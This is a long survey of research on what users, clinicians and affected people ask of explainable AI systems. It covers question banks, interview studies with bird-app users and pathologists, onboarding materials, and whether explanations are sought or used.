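The bank's most obvious weakness is that it relies on designers to report what users ask. Liao and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to cover all of users' needs. The hospital case gives some reason for concern, because six of the nine clinicians asked how to change the outcome and four asked about performance, while the IBM designers had reported only three counterfactual questions and ranked performance low. The two studies involved different products and few people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

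Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tested the bank more directly in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*. Google Scholar listed 434 citations of the bank by May 2023, but the researchers found only a few papers that had used it to study users' needs. They observed 12 art historians using an AI tool to search museum collections for images as part of their own research. Each participant thought aloud for about 25 minutes, without being prompted to talk about explanations. Three researchers then compared the art historians' comments with the bank's questions.

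The researchers added 11 questions in their analysis. Some concerned the user interface, for which they created a new category. Participants did not know what the tool could do or what a particular button was for. They also asked which museum a picture came from, why the tool showed certain images before they had searched for anything, whether it learned from their own behavior, and who was responsible for it.

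Some of these questions, such as what a button does, have little to do with AI. Liao and colleagues had left usability out of the bank, although they considered some usability guidelines relevant to explainability. Sipos and colleagues reply that a need counts whether or not designers know how to meet it. This makes sense for a design team, since a user who misunderstands a button may also misunderstand the output. But a broad definition of explanation needs makes it harder to say how much any XAI method helps meet them.

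The researchers also had trouble applying the bank, often assigning the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Terms such as "data" and "parameters" were ambiguous, so they wrote a definition for every question and advised teams to agree on definitions before starting. They had not yet tested these definitions on anyone else. Art historians may also ask different questions from other users.

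A test with patients revealed a larger gap. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) applied the bank to 31 comments that 22 patients had left over about four years. The comments were feedback on a public website that estimates the chance of a live birth after fertility treatment. Apart from raising display problems, patients most often asked why the model left out something they considered important. One woman with severe endometriosis wondered whether she should rely on the result at all. The developers had data on endometriosis but excluded it because it did not significantly predict live births, and the website did not mention this.

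Feature attribution cannot answer her question because it covers only the features that a model uses. Sivaprasad and colleagues recommend distinguishing between features that the developers tested and dropped, features that earlier research had ruled out, values that were rare in the training data, and features that the developers knew nothing about. Each case needs a different answer. For a rare value or an unknown feature, the answer may be that the prediction is less reliable for this patient.

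Other researchers have continued to adapt the bank. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) offers questions for data analysts, domain experts and data scientists, starting with what the data look like.

### Other ways to find out what people need

The way researchers ask about explanation needs can affect the answers. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, describe two opposite problems. People who are offered a specific explanation tend to accept it because there seems to be no downside, a tendency earlier researchers named the "why-not mentality". An open question avoids this, but people then have to imagine what explanation they might have wanted.

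In the fertility study's survey of 11 people with experience of the treatment, none asked in their own words about the model's reasoning, but six selected that topic from a list. Only one person mentioned accuracy unprompted, while eight picked performance or data from the list. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest that patients may struggle to put such concerns into technical terms. The why-not mentality would produce the same pattern, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

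Deters and colleagues looked for signs of confusion that software could detect automatically. They asked 66 people about programs they had recently used, what had needed explaining, and what they had done and felt at the time. The answers yielded 17 kinds of behavior, 8 system events and 14 emotions or physical reactions. For example, a user who mistypes a password once probably needs no help, but one who gets it wrong several times may need an explanation. But the signs came from people's memories, and the study did not test how reliably they indicate a need for explanation.

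#### Use-case tables

Observation requires a working system or at least a prototype. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, a preprint from late 2026, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) looked for a method teams could use earlier. A use-case table describes, step by step, how a person and a program interact to reach a goal. Software teams often write these tables before they build anything.

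Thirteen employees of one company read 12 tables, six for Microsoft Teams and six for a new program for designing electrical grids. They noted every step they wanted explained. Two coders, with a third to settle disagreements, identified 153 explanation needs, about 12 per person in roughly 45 minutes. Of these, 105 concerned the grid program, perhaps because it was specialized and the staff had only recently begun to use it.

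Burgath and colleagues compare this with earlier studies that used the same categories. Interviews also produced about 12 needs per person, in less time but with an interviewer present. Focus groups produced 5 to 10 in about an hour, and an online survey about 2. The systems and participants differed, so these numbers give only a rough idea of each method's efficiency. A longer list is not necessarily better, because a reader may ask about a step that would be obvious on the screen.

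The method tends to miss questions about the user interface, because a written description does not show the buttons that confuse people. Only one of the 153 needs concerned the interface, whereas Sipos and colleagues had to create a category for such questions. Burgath and colleagues have yet to check whether the needs their readers reported arise when people use the software. They also studied software in general, so their results may not apply to questions about how an AI model reaches an output.

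#### Mental models

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked people how they would do the AI system's task themselves in order to learn their mental models, meaning their own ideas of how something works. Ten participants thought aloud while judging whether online product reviews were real or fake. They tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points and were suspicious of long reviews, contradictions and repeated urging to buy.

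The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and explained its answers in the same terms. They then showed 166 people six reviews, each with one of these explanations and a display highlighting words important to a different classifier. People felt they understood the written explanations better than the highlights and were more satisfied with them. They also trusted the system more with the written explanations, and found them more persuasive and more helpful in making decisions.

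As in the Frogger studies, people liked explanations that resembled their own reasoning. The instructions were not designed to reproduce how the classifier reached its answer, and Naveed and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people make sense of an output without being faithful to that process. Such an explanation is a weak basis for relying on the output. ChatGPT classified every review in the comparison correctly, so the study did not show whether its explanations would also persuade people of a wrong answer.

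The cues people rely on can be wrong. One interviewee mistook a fake review for a real one because it used plain English and repeated words, and he assumed nobody would pay for such writing. An explanation that cites plain language as a sign of honesty could reinforce this mistake. Users' mental models can help designers choose words and spot misconceptions, but designers should check them against the facts before building them into an explanation.

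### Does starting from algorithms limit the questions?

Because the bank grew out of existing methods, it could lead researchers to hear only the questions that those methods can answer. Liao and colleagues guarded against this by collecting designers' own lists before showing the cards, which revealed many of the gaps. They also invited others to revise the bank, and Sipos and colleagues did so.

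The problem can return when a team chooses what to build. The guide in the 2021 design process favors techniques already available in software toolkits, and a team may prioritize questions that are both important and easy to answer. The team could then drop a patient's question about an ignored illness, even if the interviewers recorded it carefully. A team can reduce this risk by listing the questions it chose not to answer and telling users about them.

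As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, the bank also assumes supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples to make a particular kind of prediction. They tried the process on a crime-analysis system whose users also configured their own models, and those users asked about data requirements and settings that the bank did not cover. The procedure of asking, grouping and checking can be used for other kinds of AI, but the list of questions and the matching methods need revision.

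Users may also not know which explanation would answer their question. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that most systems either leave this choice to the user or fix it in advance. Only some techniques can resolve a given uncertainty, so either approach may select one that cannot. They propose having a language model match the user's question to one of the bank's question types and then run a suitable technique. They built an example for medical images but did not test it with users, and they call for studies of whether people really choose badly.

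*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a related system that tells users when the explanation on the screen cannot answer their question and provides another one. Specialized XAI tools calculate the explanations, so the language model does not have to invent them. *SimXAI* (2026) used question types from the bank to test conversational systems of this kind. Such systems make the bank easier to use because users do not have to learn its categories, but they depend on users asking questions.

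### People may not seek the explanations they say they want

In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) challenge the assumption that people will use an explanation once it is available. They draw on Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. Any of these estimates can be wrong. Someone using an AI financial planner might skip the section on its limitations because reading it would make them anxious. Another user might keep asking why a forecast is bad, mistakenly believing that understanding it would let them change the outcome.

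Neither user's behavior would be a good guide to what they need to know, because the first asks too little and the second spends time on answers that cannot improve a decision. Beretta and Rinzivillo collected no data of their own for their position paper, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

There is some evidence that people ignore explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had online participants predict whether students would drop out of university. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw this task did not follow it. Participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

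Spillner and colleagues later concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well to measure whether people took the study seriously. The task was also the easiest in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. Across the whole study, participants took about 46% less time to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. This suggests that people read selectively, which can be a sensible use of time.

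The question-driven process partly addresses Beretta and Rinzivillo's concern. Its interviewers ask why someone wants an answer and what they would do with it, which helps separate useful questions from idle ones. It helps less with information people would prefer to avoid, since they are unlikely to raise it in an interview. A team therefore has to add some explanations that nobody requested, such as a warning that the training data included few patients like the current one.

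If people look more closely when the AI disagrees with them, a system can keep its explanation short when they agree and offer more detail when they don't. But if a nurse and the model make the same mistake, she would see no disagreement and have no reason to ask a question, even though an explanation could prevent harm.

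## Interviews about explanation needs in different roles

The first XAI Question Bank relied on designers to report what their users ask. Other researchers have interviewed people directly, usually grouping them by role as builders of AI systems, non-specialist users, or people affected by the systems' decisions. These groups wanted different things from explanations, partly because the researchers gave them different tasks.

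### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organizations to learn who received explanations in organizations that used XAI methods. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use such methods, and they described the problems they hoped explanations would solve. The others described how their organizations had used explanations.

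Explanations of single outputs went mostly to machine-learning engineers, who used them to check a model before its release. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five gave explanations to engineers, and the other three gave them to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None gave explanations to loan applicants or insurance customers.

One company analyzed video of drivers' faces, and its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. An engineer can use an explanation to spot this kind of fault and fix the model, but the explanation would be of no use to a driver.

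The interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Explanations often contradicted the judgment of experts in the field, sometimes because the model had learned a meaningless correlation. Some took too long to compute, and some could reveal private training data. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and tended to pick out the same highly unusual drivers for everyone. Another firm, which served banks, had explanations that attributed 55% of a loan decision to the applicant's age. The firm hoped to show these to applicants eventually, though nobody can act on such information.

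In *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), the organizers of a one-day workshop for researchers, policymakers and industry experts urged researchers to find out how and when people outside an organization want explanations.

These interviews describe practice around 2019. Many of the organizations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most. Ehsan and colleagues found with sales staff and security analysts that giving users explanations does not solve the problem by itself.

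### Interpretation as shared work

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, for an average of 52 minutes each, about how they try to understand their models. They distinguished three roles. Builders develop the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in it. Consumers use its output to make decisions. One person can have several roles at once.

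The interviewees described working together over a long period to understand a model. At some companies, this work began before the model existed, when builders and auditors wrote a document explaining each planned feature and why using it would not break the law. During development, one doctor who built hospital models met the people giving feedback about every three weeks, "over, and over, and over again." After release, users asked new questions. When a bank's model refused a loan, the sales representatives were often more eager than the customer to know why, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals.

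Builders also used explanations to win their colleagues' trust. A data scientist in finance gave internal auditors charts and information to pass on to their superiors. As the auditors came to trust him, they gave his team more freedom to choose models. This is reasonable if the auditors learned enough to judge the models, but they may have come to trust only him. Another interviewee worried about teams that build on an AI system because everyone around them seems confident in it. Such trust would be unwarranted even if nobody had misread an explanation.

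A list of important features was often only the start of the discussion. A data scientist in healthcare found that doctors had little use for a model's top ten features if they could not act on them. A doctor told her team which five things doctors always look at, and the team had to present the prediction alongside those. The data scientist in finance said that the explanation method LIME gave him very different results from one run to the next. SHAP was more consistent, though he did not think that was enough.

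Seventeen of the 22 interviewees described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The study's findings about consumers are therefore mostly builders' beliefs about them, a weakness it shares with the original question bank. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hear from every role and suggest that researchers observe people at work.

### What users of a bird app wanted to know

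In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to people who worked with them. Each interview lasted about an hour.

A questionnaire based on the XAI Question Bank asked participants which questions they could already answer and which they were curious about. For every question, most or all participants said they could already answer it, were curious about it, or both. Interviewers then asked participants how much effort they would make to find out, and about half said they would not make much. One said, "I don't want to ruin the mystique." Those willing to make a real effort mostly worked with AI or were especially keen on birds. The questionnaire alone would have led a designer to greatly overestimate the demand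 for explanations.

Participants were more specific when they talked about using the app. Eight wanted it to show its confidence, whereas the designers at IBM had ranked questions about performance last. One participant wanted the app to mark which part of a recording contained each species, because several birds often sing at once. Some had already tested the app, for example by imitating a bird or by removing the location from a photo to see whether the answer changed. Participants described these needs before the researchers showed them any explanations, although the questionnaire may have suggested some of the needs to them.

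The researchers then presented three real identifications by the app, one correct and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation for each. The numbers of participants who mentioned each use were:

| Intended use | Participants (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Learn to identify birds without the app | 14 |
| Decide when to trust the app | 7 |
| Take better photos or recordings for it | 4 |
| Give developers more useful feedback | 3 |

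Most XAI research focuses on the second use in this table, yet twice as many people wanted to learn. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because Merlin is better at identifying birds than most of its users are. People would have less to learn from a system that recognizes faces, for example.

Fourteen participants preferred an explanation that drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each one to a similar part in a photo from the training data. This approach resembled how birders teach one another. Ten complained that a heatmap, which colors the regions of the photo that mattered most, was too coarse. Participants commonly remarked that it was "just highlighting the bird."

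The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they invented the explanations and told participants they had done so. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A beginner who reads that a marsh wren has a white eyebrow learns something true about the bird, whether or not the app used the eyebrow to identify it. But one participant pointed out that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach people the wrong thing. For someone who wants to take better photos or report a fault, an invented explanation has the same drawback as the Frogger rationales.

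*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a study of trust in the same app, describes this setting as generally low-stakes. Someone whose income or care depends on a system's output may have different priorities.

### What people asked before voting on a system

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, looked at such cases in Austria. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, each about one of two systems. Twelve discussed an algorithm that the public employment agency had developed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency had put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections, before it went into live use. The other twelve discussed a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls and also tracks sleep, movement and eating.

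Participants imagined they were voting on whether to introduce the system. They first had 15 minutes to ask a researcher anything they liked, then another 15 minutes in which they could also consult a shortened version of the XAI Question Bank. The researcher answered aloud from prepared information, and the participants then voted.

| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System context | 69 | Why introduce it? Who is responsible for it? |
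| System usage | 89 | How will it affect the job-seeker's talks with the counselor? Can you shower with it? |
| Data | 43 | Where do the data come from? Are they safe? |
| System specifications | 187 | Which features does it consider? What mistakes does it make? |

About 40% of the questions were about the system's context or usage. Explaining the model's reasoning would not answer most of these, because they are about the agency's intentions, the costs, or what happens to people afterward. Many of the 187 questions about specifications, such as whether the wristband had a certain function, were not about reasoning either.

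These totals probably understate the interest in context and usage, because most questions about data, and many about specifications, came only after participants had seen the question bank. Some participants read its questions out word for word. Participants found the question bank useful because it raised matters they had not considered, but it also introduced words they did not know. One job-seeker asked whether "trained" simply referred to input.

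What participants asked about depended heavily on the system. The wristband drew 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation, while the employment algorithm drew 28 of the 31 about the features that the system considers and 13 of the 14 about relations between people. Participants who saw high risks tended to ask why an institution wanted the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. In the votes, 11 of 12 people accepted the wristband, while five voted for the employment algorithm, six voted against it, and one declined to vote.

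After receiving the answers, four participants rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower. One of the six explained, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." A lower rating can be a sign of learning, so a team that measures success by how well people feel they understand could reject a useful explanation. Several participants preferred to rely on someone else's judgment, and one asked how the researcher would have voted.

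It is hard to generalize from this study to affected people, partly because nine of the 24 participants were professionals who might use the systems in their work (six employment counselors, two care workers and a doctor). The voting task also invited questions about purpose and cost, whereas a job-seeker whom the algorithm had already placed in a low category might be more interested in the reasons for that decision. Still, the real patients in Sivaprasad and colleagues' fertility study also asked about matters outside the model's reasoning.

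### Why a role may be a poor guide

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue against a simple rule that the studies above could suggest, which is to give engineers fault-finding tools, users practical tips, and affected people information about purpose. A role combines what people know with what they want to do, and these can vary separately. An activist may want to find faults in a model without being an engineer. A doctor and a patient may both be "end users" of a diagnostic tool, yet need different explanations. People's needs can also change as they learn, even if their role stays the same.

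Suresh and colleagues also object to ranking people from novice to expert. They instead describe three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from practice with tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, such as how a hospital works or how banks have treated a neighborhood.

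They describe needs separately, at three levels. The top level consists of the long-term goals of understanding and trust. The middle level has seven objectives, including improving a model, deciding what to do with its output, justifying that decision, and contesting it. The lowest level has five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A single task can serve several objectives.

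#### A doctor who becomes a patient

Suppose the 70-year-old from the first section, whom the hospital model flagged, is a doctor who has used the model on her own ward. The flag is delaying her discharge, and she wants to contest it. One of her two earlier admissions was for observation after a cycling accident, which is unrelated to her present illness. Without that admission, her score would be too low for a flag.

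| Person | Relevant knowledge | Objective | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor at work | Medicine, and how the ward uses the score | Decide how to respond to a flag and justify the response | What raised the score, and for which patients the model is unreliable |
| The same doctor as a patient | The same, plus the reason for her own admission | Contest the flag | What raised the score, and who can review it |
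| A patient with the same history but no medical training | The reason for the admission | Contest the flag | The same, in everyday language |

When the doctor becomes a patient, she keeps her medical knowledge, so a simplified explanation for "patients" would serve her badly. The patient without medical training has the same objective and can supply the same decisive fact. Both need to judge whether this prediction is reliable, as the doctor does at work. A feature attribution could help all three by pointing to the admissions, provided that someone on the ward asks what they were for.

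#### How far the argument goes

Suresh and colleagues tested their framework by using it to classify 58 papers on interpretable machine learning. Every category appeared in more than one paper. Improving a model came up in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and understanding how a system uses one's data in six. The emphasis on improving models fits what Bhatt and colleagues heard about explanations serving engineers.

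The exercise shows that the categories can describe the literature, but it does not show that using them helps a team design better explanations. There are nine combinations of knowledge and setting and seven objectives, so a team could in principle face 63 kinds of need before considering tasks. Personal knowledge was also the hardest kind of knowledge to identify. A role is quicker to establish, and it can indicate how much power someone has, which a description of knowledge and aims can miss. For example, a doctor working on the ward can override a flag, but as a patient would have to persuade someone else to do it.

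A team could start with roles to make sure it includes everyone, then ask about knowledge and objectives within each role. Separating knowledge from role also helps with recruiting study participants. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students might stand in for doctors when the study depends on formal medical knowledge. Participants in a study of loan decisions would need personal experience similar to that of real applicants.

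### Does it help to personalize explanations?

If a role is too coarse a category, a designer might try to tailor each explanation to the individual. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether people's characteristics matter enough to justify this. In the study, 149 people checked comments that an AI system had classified as toxic or non-toxic. The LIME explanations showed the ten most important words in each comment. Participants worked for up to 20 minutes and could correct the labels and the word weights.

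Nimmo and colleagues recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. They tested whether these were linked to how much people engaged with the system, trusted it and felt they understood it, and to their scores on a 15-point test of understanding. Only age and openness to new ideas were reliably linked to test scores: older participants and those more open to new ideas scored lower. With the personality traits held constant, someone 30 years older would score about 1.7 points lower on average. Age and the five traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they question the pursuit of finely personalized explanations.

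This is good reason to doubt that a personality test would help a designer much. But the study gave everyone the same kind of explanation, so it did not test personalization. Older people might have scored higher with a different display. To find out, researchers would have to give some people explanations matched to their characteristics and others unmatched ones. Most participants also had little experience with AI, which makes any effect of experience hard to detect.

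The results also do not contradict the framework of Suresh and colleagues, which describes differences in people's purposes and in their knowledge of a field. Everyone in the experiment had the same task, and it required no specialist knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about those differences.

Designers can allow for differences between users without profiling each one. Some Merlin users liked numerical scores and others found them overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues propose a simple picture with further details that users can open. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, reviewed 58 studies of end users and also recommend letting people request more information. Vlases and Morrison propose a system that would choose the explanation to suit the question. However, some of Schmude and colleagues' participants felt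 that something was missing but could not say what, so they would not have known what to ask for.

### From stated needs to behavior

Interviews are a good way to learn why people ask a question. A bank representative and a customer may both ask why the model refused a loan, the representative to save the sale and the customer to challenge the decision. Interviews also show which words an explanation should use. The Merlin mock-ups described birds with phrases such as "white body", but users said birders would refer to the rump, the underbelly or the wing bars, which a developer could not have learned by studying the model.

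These interviews are a poor way to estimate how common a need is. Bhatt and colleagues spoke mainly to members of one organization's network, and Hong and colleagues started with acquaintances and asked them to suggest others. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose people with varied backgrounds. If 14 of their 20 participants wanted to learn from explanations, it does not follow that 70% of Merlin's users do. Participants who did not mention a use might also have agreed with it if asked.

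It is even harder to learn from an interview what people do with an answer. Schmude and colleagues came closest by asking for a decision, but participants voted only once, after hearing the answers, so we can't tell whether the answers changed any votes. The Merlin users described what they would do with explanations that did not yet exist. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which explanations helped beginners tell birds apart, though the beginners had only two species to choose from. Researchers would have to observe Merlin's users to find out whether they would learn to recognize birds in the field or just check the name.

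## What domain experts ask before relying on an AI system

Merlin's users can learn its weaknesses by trying it on more birds. Doctors have less room for trial and error with a diagnostic system, so they depend heavily on onboarding, meaning what an organization tells and shows users about an AI system before they start using it. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) studied what medical experts want to know at this stage.

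### What 21 pathologists wanted to know

The researchers interviewed 21 pathologists about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. Pathologists examine tissue samples and grade how severe a cancer is, a difficult task on which they often disagree. The interviewers asked participants what they wanted to know before, during, and after viewing the assistant's predictions, so the predictions could not have influenced the first answers.

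The pathologists wanted to know far more than the reasons for individual predictions. Most of all, they wanted basic facts about the model as a whole at the start.

| Kind of information | What a pathologist might ask |
|---|---|
| Strengths and limitations | How well does it grade tissue that is crushed? |
| Inputs | Does it use the patient's history or only the image? |
| Point of view | Who graded the slides it learned from, and does it lean toward high or low grades? |
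| Design objective | Did the developers tune it to miss as few tumors as possible or to avoid false alarms? |
| Comparison with colleagues | Does it judge borderline cases the way I do? |

A model's "point of view" comes from the people who assigned the grades it learned from. If they tended to grade severely, the model will too. A pathologist who disagrees with the model also needs to know whether those people were specialists in prostate cancer or generalists like herself.

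The design objective affects what a prediction means. If the developers tuned a model to miss as few tumors as possible, it will mark some healthy tissue, so a marked area is a reason to look again more than a cause for alarm. If they tuned it to avoid false alarms, an unmarked area is less reassuring.

Participants compared these needs with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion, including a colleague's standards and how well those fit their own habits. A pathologist can discount a high grade from a colleague who usually grades high, but she cannot do this with an AI assistant she has just started using.

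### Why reasons for a single prediction do not answer these questions

Suppose the hospital from the first section wants to miss fewer patients, so it lowers its model's threshold for a flag from 1.0 to 0.7. The feature attribution for the 70-year-old patient stays the same, but a flag now means less, because the 60-year-old with the same record and a score of 0.8 also gets one. A nurse who sees only the attribution cannot tell which objective the hospital chose.

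The attribution also leaves out what the developers counted as deterioration, which might have been transfers to intensive care or every urgent call to a doctor. This choice would affect the weights, but nobody could work it out from the weights alone. To learn the model's strengths and limitations, someone has to compare many outputs with what happened to the patients. Comparing the model with colleagues also requires data on the colleagues.

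A nurse might infer some of the answers by reading hundreds of these explanations and following up with the patients. That would take months, and any mistakes she made in the meantime could harm patients.

### How writing the onboarding materials changed the model

The same research team then tried to answer the pathologists' questions in a slide deck, but often did not have the answers (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*).

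Pathologists asked how the model handled types of tissue they themselves found difficult. The developers could not measure this because they had collected labels only for cancer grades. Labeling the tissue types required expensive expert time, so they put it off. When the model stopped improving, they needed the same labels to find the kinds of cases in which it failed. The new labels helped them improve the model and tell users about its limits.

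Other answers were scattered among the engineers. The model had learned to match visual patterns, not how cells grow, so it might mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. No pathologist would make that mistake, and one who saw it might stop trusting the model altogether. Nobody had listed such oddities, so the team had to collect them from the people who had built different parts of the model.

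Engineers' answers also needed translation. When the team asked an engineer from another group to describe a model's inputs, the engineer answered "images and metadata." The team then asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive, and the engineer mentioned the progression of the disease over time.

Pathologists' reactions also led the developers to change the model's objective. The pathologists minded false alarms less than missed tumors, since they could review a marked area but might never look at an unmarked one. The developers tuned the model to miss less tumor tissue and collected more training examples of the cases that pathologists found hardest. Cai and colleagues recommend drafting onboarding materials before the model is finished, when such changes are easier to make.

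#### The advice that pathologists used

Common performance figures did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the model, partly because they did not know their own error rates. The team therefore compared the model with general pathologists, grade by grade. The model was better than they were at telling the mildest cancers, grade group 1, from grade group 2, and could help them avoid grading the mildest cases too high. The slides advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to look carefully at the model's answer if it was 1.

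Twenty general pathologists received the slides before an experiment reported in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020). Each graded 240 biopsies twice, with and without the AI assistant, at least four weeks apart. With the assistant, they agreed more often with specialists' grades and worked faster.

Seventeen of them later answered questions about the onboarding. Many named the advice on grade groups 1 and 2 as the most useful part. Others valued knowing that specialists had provided the grades against which the team tested the model. Nine mentioned the advice when asked what they remembered, and eight did not. Cai and colleagues compared the accuracy of these two groups:

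| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the advice (9) | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Did not mention it (8) | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

Without the assistant, the pathologists who remembered the advice did about as well as those who didn't, so they were probably not just better pathologists. But they may have paid more attention to everything about the assistant, and the researchers thought of comparing the two groups only after the experiment. All 20 pathologists received the onboarding slides, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have worked with the assistant without them.

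The team had sent participants a summary every week for eight weeks, but half of them still did not mention its main point. One participant said the material was hard to absorb before seeing the tool in use. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* describes a tutorial that addresses this by showing radiologists a scan with an obvious cancer, one on which the system raises a false alarm, and one on which it misses a nodule. One version of the tutorial adds four questions with feedback so that radiologists can check whether they understand the system's limits.

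### What other clinicians asked for

Later interviews in other branches of medicine produced many of the same requests. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. Most wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. Five of the nine clinicians in Liao and colleagues' hospital case had wanted to know the same thing. One clinician in the Dutch study said that if all the training patients had cancer at stage N1 (the N stage describes spread to the lymph nodes), doctors would need to know whether the model also suited a patient at N2.

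Mingels and colleagues cite a case in which a tool's intended use mattered. Developers built a tool called INFLUENCE to estimate the risk that breast cancer would return in patients who had completed treatment. Others used it to choose the first treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations. An explanation of each estimate would not necessarily have revealed that the tool was not designed for this decision.

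Clinicians also wanted performance figures they could connect to a decision. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes how well a model separates patients with and without a condition across all thresholds. One clinician objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of missed cases and false alarms for a particular question.

In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) found a similar problem with another standard measure of accuracy. They showed 12 health professionals and 4 students a tutorial for a system that assesses how stroke patients move during exercises. Participants wanted a benchmark for the accuracy figure, an account of the system's practical benefits, and a chance to try it. They build trust in colleagues over time, and suggested repeated trials in which they could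 give feedback and refine what the system was meant to do.

In intensive care, much of what clinicians consider is never recorded on a computer. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven doctors and nurses at a Bristol hospital in two groups. One doctor said, "you need to stand at the end of the bed" to judge whether a patient is ready to leave the unit. A patient with delirium may have good readings but still need constant attention, and the receiving ward may be short of staff at the weekend. When a system recommends discharge, clinicians therefore need to know which of these factors it leaves out. No consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, took part in the study, and the group discussions lasted only about 35 minutes.

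Studies differ on how much clinicians care about explanations of individual predictions. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, showed 11 Dutch clinicians examples of feature attributions, counterfactuals and simple rules. The clinicians wanted background on the model as well as explanations, and the interviews suggested that feature attributions can be hard to believe because they are so simple. Röber and colleagues also cite earlier interviews with ten clinicians who liked feature attributions because they drew attention to relevant facts about a patient. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians who had used a system valued its explanations more than its predictions.

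These results are compatible with *Hello AI*. A doctor may need facts about the whole model to decide whether to use it, and then reasons for a particular output to decide what to do for a patient. The interviews cannot show how much either kind of information improves care. The samples were small, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to volunteer.

### Questions from law, journalism and the public sector

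Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in the United States: six in medicine, four in journalism, two in law, and four in public health and welfare. They distinguished adoption, a person's choice to consult an AI tool regularly, from reliance on its advice. Reliance, whether appropriate or not, is possible only if the person uses the tool.

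A participant with legal experience described a problem much like the pathologists'. Courts once heard from probation officers and other experts about a defendant's risk of reoffending, and the defense could question their expertise. Now a defense lawyer may receive only a score, and the participant objected that a lawyer cannot cross-examine a score like an expert witness. As Rudin pointed out about COMPAS, users of such a score may not know what it leaves out.

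A medical participant said that doctors are used to being confused and asking a colleague for help, but most AI decision tools give a recommendation once and do not answer questions. People in journalism and medicine spoke more favorably of chatbots because chatbots allow a conversation. But a chatbot's answer may be plausible without being faithful, so questioning it is less of a safeguard than cross-examining a witness.

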